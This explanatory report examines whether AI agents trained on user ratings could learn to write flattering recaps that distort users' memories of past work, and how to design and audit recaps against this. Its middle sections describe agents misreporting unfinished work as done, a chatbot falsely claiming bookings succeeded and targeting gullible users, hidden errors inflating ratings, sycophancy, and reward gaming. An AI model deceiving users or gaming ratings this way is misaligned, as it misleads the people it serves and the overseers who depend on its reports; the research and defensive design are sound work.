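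Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they remembered correctly. They rated their confidence about an idea's source at about 80 out of 100 when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, compared with 85 when they had done both themselves. In the first case, they were if anything slightly more confident when they were wrong. Overall, they overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

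These errors are not a misinformation effect, because no participant received a false account of the first session. They are closer to a control group's errors, and any experiment on recaps would have to subtract them. They also mean that, even before a recap, a user may remember the agent's best idea as her own and may therefore rate the agent too low. An accurate recap would correct her. A flattering recap that credited her with the idea would agree with what she already believes, so she would have little reason to question it.

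### The combination that these experiments leave out

Each of these experiments covers part of what happens when a user rates an agent's work after discussing it with the agent:

| Experiment | Did participants take part in the event? | Source of the false account | Was memory tested? | Did participants rate the experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in the mall | Supposedly, as children | Researchers, citing a relative | Yes | No |
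| Altered witness statements | No, they watched it | Researchers, citing the participant or another witness | Yes | No |
| Altered symptom ratings | Yes | Researchers or a computer program | Not separately | Yes |
| AI summary of a car accident | No, they watched it | AI text that researchers had altered | Yes | No |
| Ideas written with a chatbot | Yes | None | Yes | No |

None of these studies gave people an AI's recap of work they had done with it, then both tested their memory of that work and asked them to rate it. The case for concern therefore depends on two steps that researchers have studied separately. A false recap would have to change what the user remembers or believes, and that change would have to affect her rating.

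A rise in scores after a flattering recap would not establish both steps. After reading the recap, the user might remember the same events but judge them more kindly, just as people in the face experiment may have revised their preferences without misremembering anything. She might also give a higher score out of politeness. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to measure memory and ratings in the same people and include a group that gave ratings without reading a recap.

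## Could an agent trained on user ratings learn to distort what users remember?

If a false recap leads a user to remember an agent's work as better than it was, and she rates it higher as a result, an agent trained on such ratings could learn to produce more false recaps. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before receiving a high rating, which can include the recap as well as the work.

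Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on people's judgments. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then use its predictions as the reward when training the main model. Several experiments have examined what else models learn when they are trained to get human approval, but none involved users' memory.

### When the rating depends on memory

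Unless she goes back and checks, a user who rates Monday's work on Thursday can only rate what she remembers of it. A simple model of her rating has two parts:

rating = a score that rises with remembered quality

remembered quality = actual quality + her own memory errors + the shift caused by the recap

The agent can therefore get a higher rating by doing better work or by giving a recap that makes her remember the work more favourably. A developer who sees only the rating can't tell which happened.

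An invented example shows when the shift would pay. Suppose a user's rating is 9 minus the number of faults she remembers, and she remembers four:

| What happens before the rating | Faults she remembers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 4 | 5 |
| The recap removes one fault from her memory | 3 | 6 |
| She catches the distortion | 4 | 1 |

The last rating is so low because she is now angry about the recap as well. If p is the chance that she catches it, the average rating after a distorted recap is:

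6 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 6 − 5p

This is higher than 5 only if p is below 20%. In general, distortion raises the expected rating if the chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + loss), which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 4).

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the user took the error for an honest slip and gave 4 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 50%. People may well be that forgiving. When Stille and colleagues secretly altered participants' answers, those who noticed usually assumed they had made a mistake themselves.

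The example assumes, however, that the recap always works if she doesn't catch it. Misinformation effects in the older experiments were often around 20 percentage points. If an uncaught distortion removes the fault from memory only one time in five and otherwise changes nothing, the average uncaught rating is 5.2, and distortion raises the overall average rating only if the chance of being caught is below about 5%.

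Leaving something out is safer for the agent than saying something false. Suppose there were five faults and the user has forgotten one. A complete recap would remind her of it and lower her rating to 4, while a recap that omits it would leave the rating at 5. The shorter recap contains no false statement and doesn't change her memory, so there is little for her to catch. Training would also reward reminding her of successes she had forgotten. The agent could therefore learn to write recaps that are one-sided even though every sentence is accurate.

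### Why the agent needs no intention to deceive

Recaps can go wrong by accident, for example when an agent works from notes that omit a user's complaint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 recaps omit a complaint this way and get slightly higher ratings as a result. If each round of training raises the odds of such a recap by a fifth, about two thirds of recaps will omit a complaint after 20 rounds. This only requires training to make highly rated recaps more common. The agent doesn't need to want a better score or know anything about human memory.

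An agent trained on user ratings could learn to distort what users remember only if four conditions hold. First, it must sometimes write recaps that hide or understate faults, because training can't reinforce something the agent never produces. Second, training must apply the rating to the recap, and not only to the work it describes. Third, users must give higher ratings after such recaps. Fourth, users must seldom check the recaps, or the penalties will outweigh the gains.

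### Agents already overstate their work

There is good evidence that coding agents sometimes give flattering accounts of their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the false claims that agents made in such accounts. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated how well the task had gone, and the most common type, with 110 claims, presented unfinished work as complete. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often agents make them.

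In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". But it had put the result somewhere other than where the user's request was tracking, so the work had not been delivered. In another, an agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100 results, and the user's next attempt hung.

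Both agents reported on their work right after finishing it and described things the user had not watched, so the user had no memory for the report to alter. In the second case, she could find the problem within moments. A recap of a conversation from several days earlier would be harder to check.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents often left requested work unfinished and commonly gave misleading accounts of it. It suggests that training may have rewarded the appearance of completion. An agent can easily do a simple task and truthfully report it done, but a long or tedious task takes much more effort to finish and no more effort to claim as finished. If this explanation is right, agents should be most inclined to give distorted recaps when better work is hardest to achieve. The explanation is only a possibility, however, because the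 benchmark measured the agents' behavior, not its cause.

The same paper points out that developers often give a single reward to an agent's entire run. If the run includes a recap, a high rating reinforces the recap along with the work. A developer who applied Thursday's rating only to Monday's steps would avoid reinforcing the recap, although the recap could still have inflated the rating.

### Do developers train on what users think?

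*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on the reactions of people using it. Cursor collects these reactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

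The agent also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

Most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete outcome. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. If the user has not followed the work and reads a summary instead, her feedback will also depend more on the agent's account.

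The best-known case of training on ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

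One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

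The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had reacted well. A trial that relies on user ratings will count a fault as an improvement if the fault makes people rate the model too highly.

In this episode, the model was agreeable about users' opinions and plans. Nothing suggests that it misdescribed past work or changed anyone's memory. But the episode shows that millions of people can be using a model trained on user ratings before anyone establishes what behavior those ratings reward.

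Another team decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found that users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question early on, but gave a thumbs-up at the end, when it thanked them or wished them a good night. The predictions also depended too much on how pleased the user had been earlier in the conversation. The developers concluded that a model trained directly on these signals would exploit them, so they used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

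A recap is likely to come near the end of a conversation about finished work, when users give ratings. Training could then easily link the recap with a high score, even if the user gave that score for another reason.

### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

The most direct experiment on learning from users' ratings is reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on conversations with simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The training made the chatbot's replies more like those that got a thumbs-up and less like those that got a thumbs-down.

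In one scenario, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as though it had never attempted the booking. The model had already had ordinary safety training, and its behaviour in this scenario was almost entirely acceptable at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

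Williams and colleagues attribute this to imperfect feedback, not to their training method. Chance variation between replies was enough for the method to learn from. They also found that in a therapy scenario, the models' written reasoning before a reply nearly always described harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

In another test using the therapy scenario, most simulated users rated harmful encouragement poorly, but a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated it well. Even when this minority made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

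This finding changes the invented example. Suppose 90 of 100 users always check recaps and 10 never do. If the agent distorts every recap, its average rating falls from 5 to 1.5. If it can tell the groups apart and distorts recaps only for the 10, the average rises to 5.1. So the fourth condition, that users seldom check, may need to hold only for a group the agent can identify. The developer might not notice, because most users would still get accurate recaps.

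Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change in the trained models. Adding ordinary safety data did not do much to prevent the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training material. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying to users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer them away from booking. An agent trained with a filter for false statements in recaps might similarly learn to leave things out.

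Rewards that arrive long after the behaviour are usually harder to learn from. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found the training unstable and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with conversations of one or two steps. This offers limited reassurance about an agent's recaps of past work, because a recap can come immediately before the rating even if the work happened much earlier.

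The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, and acknowledged that one scenario was unrealistic. The results show what training can do if people rate conversations this way, but not how many people do. The booking scenario also differs from a recap because the user never saw the error that the chatbot misled her about. A distorted recap would have to compete with her memory of something she had seen.

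### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A mathematical analysis from the same year explains why hidden events cause trouble. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a person compares two runs of an agent but sees only some of what happened in each. She imagines what might have happened, judges how likely each possibility is, and rates the run by its average value across those possibilities:

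apparent value of a run = average true value of everything that might have happened, given what she saw

Standard RLHF treats a person's ratings as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise apparent value. Suppose an agent is installing software and can hide error messages. In this example, with invented numbers, the person values an untouched system at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −5, and a failure that the agent has hidden at −6. If she sees no messages, she thinks the agent either hid a failure, with probability h, or left the system untouched, so she values the run at −6h. She therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one whenever h is below five sixths. Even if she thinks the probability of a hidden failure is one half, she values the run at −3 and so rewards the agent for hiding the failure.

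Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained agent makes people overestimate its work more than the best possible agent would, and it appears to perform better. They also define a less obvious problem, overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real value to keep people from underestimating its work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An agent could do the same with a long, accurate recap.

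Their main theorem covers cases in which each event always produces the same observation. In these cases, an agent that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In small simulations, the researchers tried a version of RLHF that took account of what the person couldn't see. It found the best behaviour in three of four cases where the ordinary version had failed. But the method requires knowing what the person would believe after each observation, which is hard to establish even for simple tasks.

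Lang and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover an agent's recaps of what happened, because it assumes that what a person sees depends only on the events themselves and not on what the agent tells her. They mention the alternative, giving the example of an AI that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that it is growing, but set it aside. They also assume that the person has no changing internal state. To cover recaps, the model would have to let her beliefs depend on her faded memory and the agent's words as well as on what she originally saw. The agent would then have another way to make its work seem more valuable, though the theorem doesn't show how strong the effect would be in people.

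### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general user preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

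Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The evaluators also approved more of the outputs that were wrong, as these percentages show:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
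| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not getting lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model's wrong outputs misled people much less often.

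These figures need a serious qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

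With the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correct answers. Chandna and colleagues tested only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Wen's team told Chandna's team that limiting the information was deliberate, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

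The correction matters for delayed ratings because a user who has forgotten most of Monday's work is in a similar position to a reward model without the story. Neither can easily check an account, so a persuasive one may score as well as a true one. But missing information may not be enough to cause the problem. When Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the model still did not trade correctness for reward. They accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in real products, but they question how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF with paid evaluators.

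### Ratings given after the outcome is known

If users were asked for ratings later, they would have time to discover faults. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a version of this idea with a shopping chatbot that could see each product's features, which the customer had to ask about. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television she bought had the resolution she needed. In both cases, a language model played the customer.

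They then tested the two versions with 200 people, who decided whether to buy and then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating from 1 to 5. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
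| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. On average, then, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Yet their immediate ratings were slightly higher than the other group's.

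The first chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as telling a customer that two televisions had a resolution neither offered. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later tested models from the same project and reported that RLHF had made them more indifferent to the truth. Because the paper reused those models, it extends the finding to more tests but doesn't independently replicate the training.

In the shopping experiment, people gave their second rating moments after the first, so it was reliable information about the outcome that helped, rather than the delay. Liang and colleagues explain that this information has to be independent of the chatbot's replies, because raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating if it can't affect what the customer learns about the outcome. A delayed rating lacks this protection when it follows the agent's own recap, because part of what the user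 knows about the outcome then comes from the agent she is rating.

There is also evidence that users sometimes reward conversations that may not serve them well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that those with moderate or severe potential to disempower people in ways they would regret had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. People may have missed the risk or wanted to defer to the chatbot, and neither explanation requires them to misremember anything.

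### Reasons to doubt that this will happen

No published study appears to show an agent learning to change what users remember. In the training experiments, models learned to misdescribe things that people couldn't see or easily check. An agent could therefore plausibly learn to do the same in recaps, but changing a memory is harder than filling a gap in someone's knowledge.

Transcripts also make distortion easier to detect. A user who doubts a recap can scroll up to Monday's conversation, while a witness to a car accident can't go back and watch it again. Developers can compare recaps with records of the work across many users. If anyone checks, distortion has less benefit, and a single exposed case could damage trust in a product far more than one bad rating suggests. The transcript is less useful for work the user didn't see, because she would have to read the agent's logs.

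People are also hardest to mislead about what they noticed most. Nearly everyone in Loftus's wallet experiment rejected the wrong colour, and participants in Stille and colleagues' study corrected 61% of the changes to their own answers. If users caught distorted recaps that often, the average rating in the invented example would fall from 5 to about 3. Users usually remember best the faults that lower their ratings most, so an agent would have more success distorting minor details, which affect ratings less.

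Developers may never train on delayed ratings of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* kept users' ratings out of direct training, and Cursor looks at whether code stays in use, which a recap can't easily change. Cursor's researchers also argue that real users with work to finish are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to game the reward shows them what to fix. This works for failures that users or developers notice, but a user who believes a distorted recap would give a satisfied rating and have no complaint.

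Finally, an agent may have easier ways to raise its ratings. Thanking the user, agreeing with her or praising her request can raise ratings without changing her memory of the work. Training tends to reinforce whatever raises ratings soonest, and the GPT-4o update suggests that this may be ordinary flattery.

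## How can an agent discuss past work without distorting the user's memory?

Police interviewers also need people to talk about past events without changing what they remember, and psychologists have been developing methods for them for about forty years. In all of them, the interviewer gets the witness's own account before giving her any information, and then asks mostly about things she has mentioned. An agent can do the same. It also has a log of what happened, which police usually lack, so it can correct a user's mistakes as well as avoid adding its own.

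### The Cognitive Interview

The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the best-known of these methods, the Cognitive Interview. The interviewer chats with the witness to put her at ease, then asks her to picture the scene again and remember what she was thinking and feeling, because these cues can bring back other details. The interviewer lets her report everything she remembers without interruption before asking open questions. In the full version, she also retells the event in a different order and from someone else's point of view.

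Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The cognitive interview*, combined 25 years of research and found that Cognitive Interviews produced a large increase in correct details and a smaller increase in errors compared with ordinary interviews. In an earlier meta-analysis of 55 comparisons, with nearly 2,500 people, correct details rose by 0.87 standard deviations and wrong ones by 0.28. About 85% of the details from Cognitive Interviews were correct, compared with 82% from ordinary interviews. People therefore say more without becoming less accurate overall, though a longer account usually contains more mistakes in total.

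### A booklet for witnesses

British police rarely have time for a full Cognitive Interview. *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence* (Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, 2009) therefore introduces the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses complete alone. Its first section explains why the instructions matter. The second asks witnesses to picture the scene again and write down everything they remember without guessing. They then describe the people involved, sketch the scene, and answer questions about details they may not have mentioned, such as the lighting or other witnesses. The booklet is the same for every type of crime, so it is unlikely to introduce false details about a particular one.

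In their first study, 55 people watched a film of an attempted car break-in and reported it in one of three ways:

| Method | Correct details | Share of reported details that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free written account | 41.5 | 91 |
| Self-Administered Interview | 70.7 | 89 |
| Cognitive Interview, shortened | 84.5 | 93 |

The booklet produced about 29 more correct details than the free account and four more wrong ones. In the second study, half of the 42 participants completed the booklet straight after the film, and everyone wrote a free account a week later. In that account, those who had completed the booklet gave 62 correct details with 93% accuracy, compared with 46 details and 88% for the others.

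*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern across 19 studies. In first accounts, people using the booklet gave about 23 more correct details and three more wrong ones, and their accuracy was about two percentage points lower. In later accounts, people who had completed it gave about 11 more correct details and were about three points more accurate. Two of the five authors helped develop the booklet. Studies with weaker methods tended to report larger gains in correct details in first accounts.

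Giving an early account may matter more than using this booklet. The booklet's later benefit tended to be smaller when the comparison group had also written an early account, although this difference could be due to chance. If so, agents might not need the booklet, which took people about half an hour to complete. Few users would spend that long describing work on a spreadsheet. Horry and colleagues also cite studies in which the booklet added fewer correct details if witnesses completed it a day or more after the event. An agent that needs a user's own account of their work should therefore ask for it the same day.

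An early account also seems to preserve memories when misinformation follows. *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*, by Gabbert, Hope and colleagues, reports two experiments in which participants watched a film and encountered misinformation some time later. Those who had completed the interview booklet later gave 86 correct details in one experiment and 26 in the other, compared with 48 and 11 for those who hadn't. These figures don't show whether the booklet reduced how many false details people repeated, and in Jason Chan's experiments early recall made people more likely to repeat false details.

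### Open questions

Protocols for interviewing children pay particular attention to the wording of questions. In one of the most thoroughly tested, from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, the interviewer explains the ground rules, builds rapport and has the child practise telling a story before asking about the event. Most such protocols follow a similar order, according to *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*.

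Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, set out the types of question from most to least open. The last column below adds invented equivalents for an agent:

| Type of question | Example with a child | Usual effect | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me everything that happened" | Longest and most accurate answers | "What do you remember about Monday's work?" |
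| Open follow-up | "Tell me more about that" | More detail on something the child has mentioned | "You mentioned the totals. What happened with them?" |
| Directive | "Where were you?" | Narrower but generally accurate answers | "When did you notice that?" |
| Choice or yes/no | "Was it day or night?" | Very short answers and some guessing | "Was that before or after lunch?" |
| Suggestive | "He hit you, didn't he?" | Highest risk of false details | "I caught that error quickly, didn't I?" |

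Sun and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could conduct such an interview. It wrote questions in real time, and a researcher asked them to 40 children aged six to eight who had watched a video. Untrained people interviewed another 38 children. About the same proportion of questions followed the guidelines in both groups. ChatGPT's interviews had fewer questions but produced as much correct information and less false information. The amount of false information per question did not differ, so ChatGPT's advantage seems to have come from having fewer questions. An agent could likewise stop asking once the user has said what she remembers.

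A later paper, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, included an experiment, its first, in which either a language model or a person built rapport with children before they answered the same memory questions. The children remembered more accurately after talking to the model than after talking to the person. Friendly conversation is therefore compatible with accurate recall, at least when the conversation doesn't concern the event.

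### Chatbots that help adults remember

The chatbot that Dando and Adam built asked a fixed series of questions, so it could not embellish a witness's answers as the MIT robbery chatbot had. Ninety adults watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery, and two thirds of them gave a brief account within ten minutes, either to the chatbot or to a person. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone. On average, those who had talked to the chatbot correctly recalled 56.7 of 111 possible details, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. The chatbot group did not make significantly more errors than the group with no early account.

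Suggestion is harder to prevent when a language model writes its own replies. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery and then write a witness statement with the help of GPT. Some used the default model, and the others used a version instructed to follow a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. An hour later, people who had used the instructed version had a sense of how clearly they remembered the event that better matched their actual recall. People who had used the default model judged the intruder more harshly.

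Some users of the default model asked it for details they might have missed. A model that has not seen the video can only guess at these, and its guesses may sound like evidence. The study was small and had no group that wrote statements without GPT, so it can't show whether either version improved or harmed memory. But it suggests that instructions can affect how people judge their own memories after talking to the same model.

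### Asking about past work

These experiments suggest a sequence for an agent. When it finishes the work on Monday, it asks the user for a short account in her own words and saves her answer unedited. On Thursday, it asks what she remembers before telling her anything. If the developer wants a rating that the recap can't influence, the agent should also collect it before the recap. A second rating afterwards would show how much the recap changed her opinion.

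Suppose the agent asks, "How happy were you that I caught the formula error before it caused problems?" The question assumes that there was an error, that the agent caught it, that it caused no problems and that the user was happy. In the earlier example, the agent broke the spreadsheet and the user complained, but she may still accept these claims, as some of Loftus's participants accepted the barn. Two neutral questions can replace it:

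> What do you remember about Monday's work on the spreadsheet?
>
> How would you rate that work, from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent)?

Asking only what went well could also distort the user's memory, even though the question assumes nothing false about a particular event. Recalling some parts of an experience can make related parts harder to recall later, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Dando and Adam describe the evidence from eyewitness studies as very mixed, but an agent can easily avoid the risk by asking about the work as a whole.

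While the user is answering, the agent should acknowledge what she says without judging it. Confirmatory feedback such as "Exactly, great memory" can make her feel more certain of a mistaken answer. If she wrongly says that the agent found the error, it should use the log to correct her once she has finished. It should correct mistakes in its own favour as readily as mistakes against it.

### Rewriting a slanted recap

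Here is an invented recap of the same work:

> On Monday I found and fixed a formula error in your budget, and the tests passed. You were happy with the result.

Now suppose that the log shows the agent's own edit causing the error, a complaint from the user, and tests of only three of the ten sheets. A better recap would be:

> At 10:14 on Monday I changed a formula in column D and broke the totals. At 10:31 you wrote, "Column D doesn't add up." I repaired the formula at 10:40 and tested three of the ten sheets, which all passed. At 10:45 you wrote, "OK, works now, but that took a while." I think the other seven sheets are fine because they use the same formula, but I have not tested them.

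In the second version, the agent states its mistake as directly as the repair. It replaces "you were happy" with the user's exact words, including her criticism. Quoting only "OK, works now" would have been accurate but misleading. The last sentence distinguishes what the agent believes from what it checked.

An agent should write its recap of past work from the original log, because its condensed notes may omit details such as a complaint. If part of the log is missing, the agent should say so and not guess at what happened. It should also link each claim to the relevant log entry, especially if the user has already given her own account, which may make her more suggestible. Unlike a general "I may be wrong," a link lets her check a particular claim.

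### An audit with three groups

The rules above come mostly from research on witnesses, so a developer would still need to test whether they protect users' memories of an agent's work. A few days after the work, an audit could randomly assign users to receive no recap, an accurate recap that people have checked against the log, or the agent's usual recap. The two recaps should be similar in length and tone so that these don't explain any difference in ratings.

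All users then rate the work and answer neutral questions about it, such as who first noticed the error. The auditors compare these answers with the log. They also ask users whether they remember each detail from the work itself or only from the recap, which helps separate false memories from trust in the agent. Half of each group should rate the work first and half should answer the questions first, because remembering faults may lower a rating and giving a high rating may make people reluctant to mention faults.

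Independent judges score the work from the full log and the finished product. They must not know the user's rating or which recap she read. Users may be more generous than judges overall, so the important comparison is how the gap between users' ratings and judges' scores differs between groups.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the work had four faults and that a user's rating is 9 minus the number she remembers. The judges give the work 5. The audit might then produce these averages:

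| Group | Faults remembered | Rating | Rating minus judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recap | 3.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Accurate recap | 3.8 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Agent's recap, if it distorts memory | 2.2 | 6.8 | +1.8 |
| Agent's recap, if it corrects forgetting | 3.8 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

Without a recap, users forget some faults and rate the work slightly too highly. A distorting recap makes them remember even fewer faults and moves their ratings further from the judges' score. An honest, accurate recap brings both their memories and their ratings closer to the record.

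Higher ratings alone would not prove that a recap had distorted a user's memory. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often claim an AI's ideas as their own, so an accurate recap could raise a user's rating by reminding her what the agent contributed. Her memory would then match the log more closely, and her rating would be closer to the judges' score. If ratings rose further above the judges' scores but answers on the memory test stayed the same, politeness or a more generous judgment of the same events would explain the rise better than false memory.

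Auditors should also score memory for successes and faults separately. A one-sided recap might remind users of successes without making them forget any faults. They would then remember as many faults as the group given no recap, but fewer than the group given an accurate one. A single accuracy score could hide the missing faults, because remembering more successes would raise it.

The audit would need many users to detect a small effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

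people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

If ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the auditors would need about 256 people per group to detect a half-point difference. Their analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who ignored the recap, because people who choose to read it may differ from those who don't. Repeating the audit after each round of training on user ratings would show whether the agent's recaps were becoming more misleading.

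### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

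A recap that raises an agent's rating by a point would probably not meet the harm requirement. The ban could more plausibly apply if an agent falsely convinced a business owner that it had tested her backups, and she then deleted the originals and lost her accounts. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the recap was a manipulative or deceptive technique. An accidental omission from the agent's notes probably would not qualify. The case would be harder if the agent had learned from user ratings to hide its failures, because the ban covers effects as well as aims but also describes the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive.
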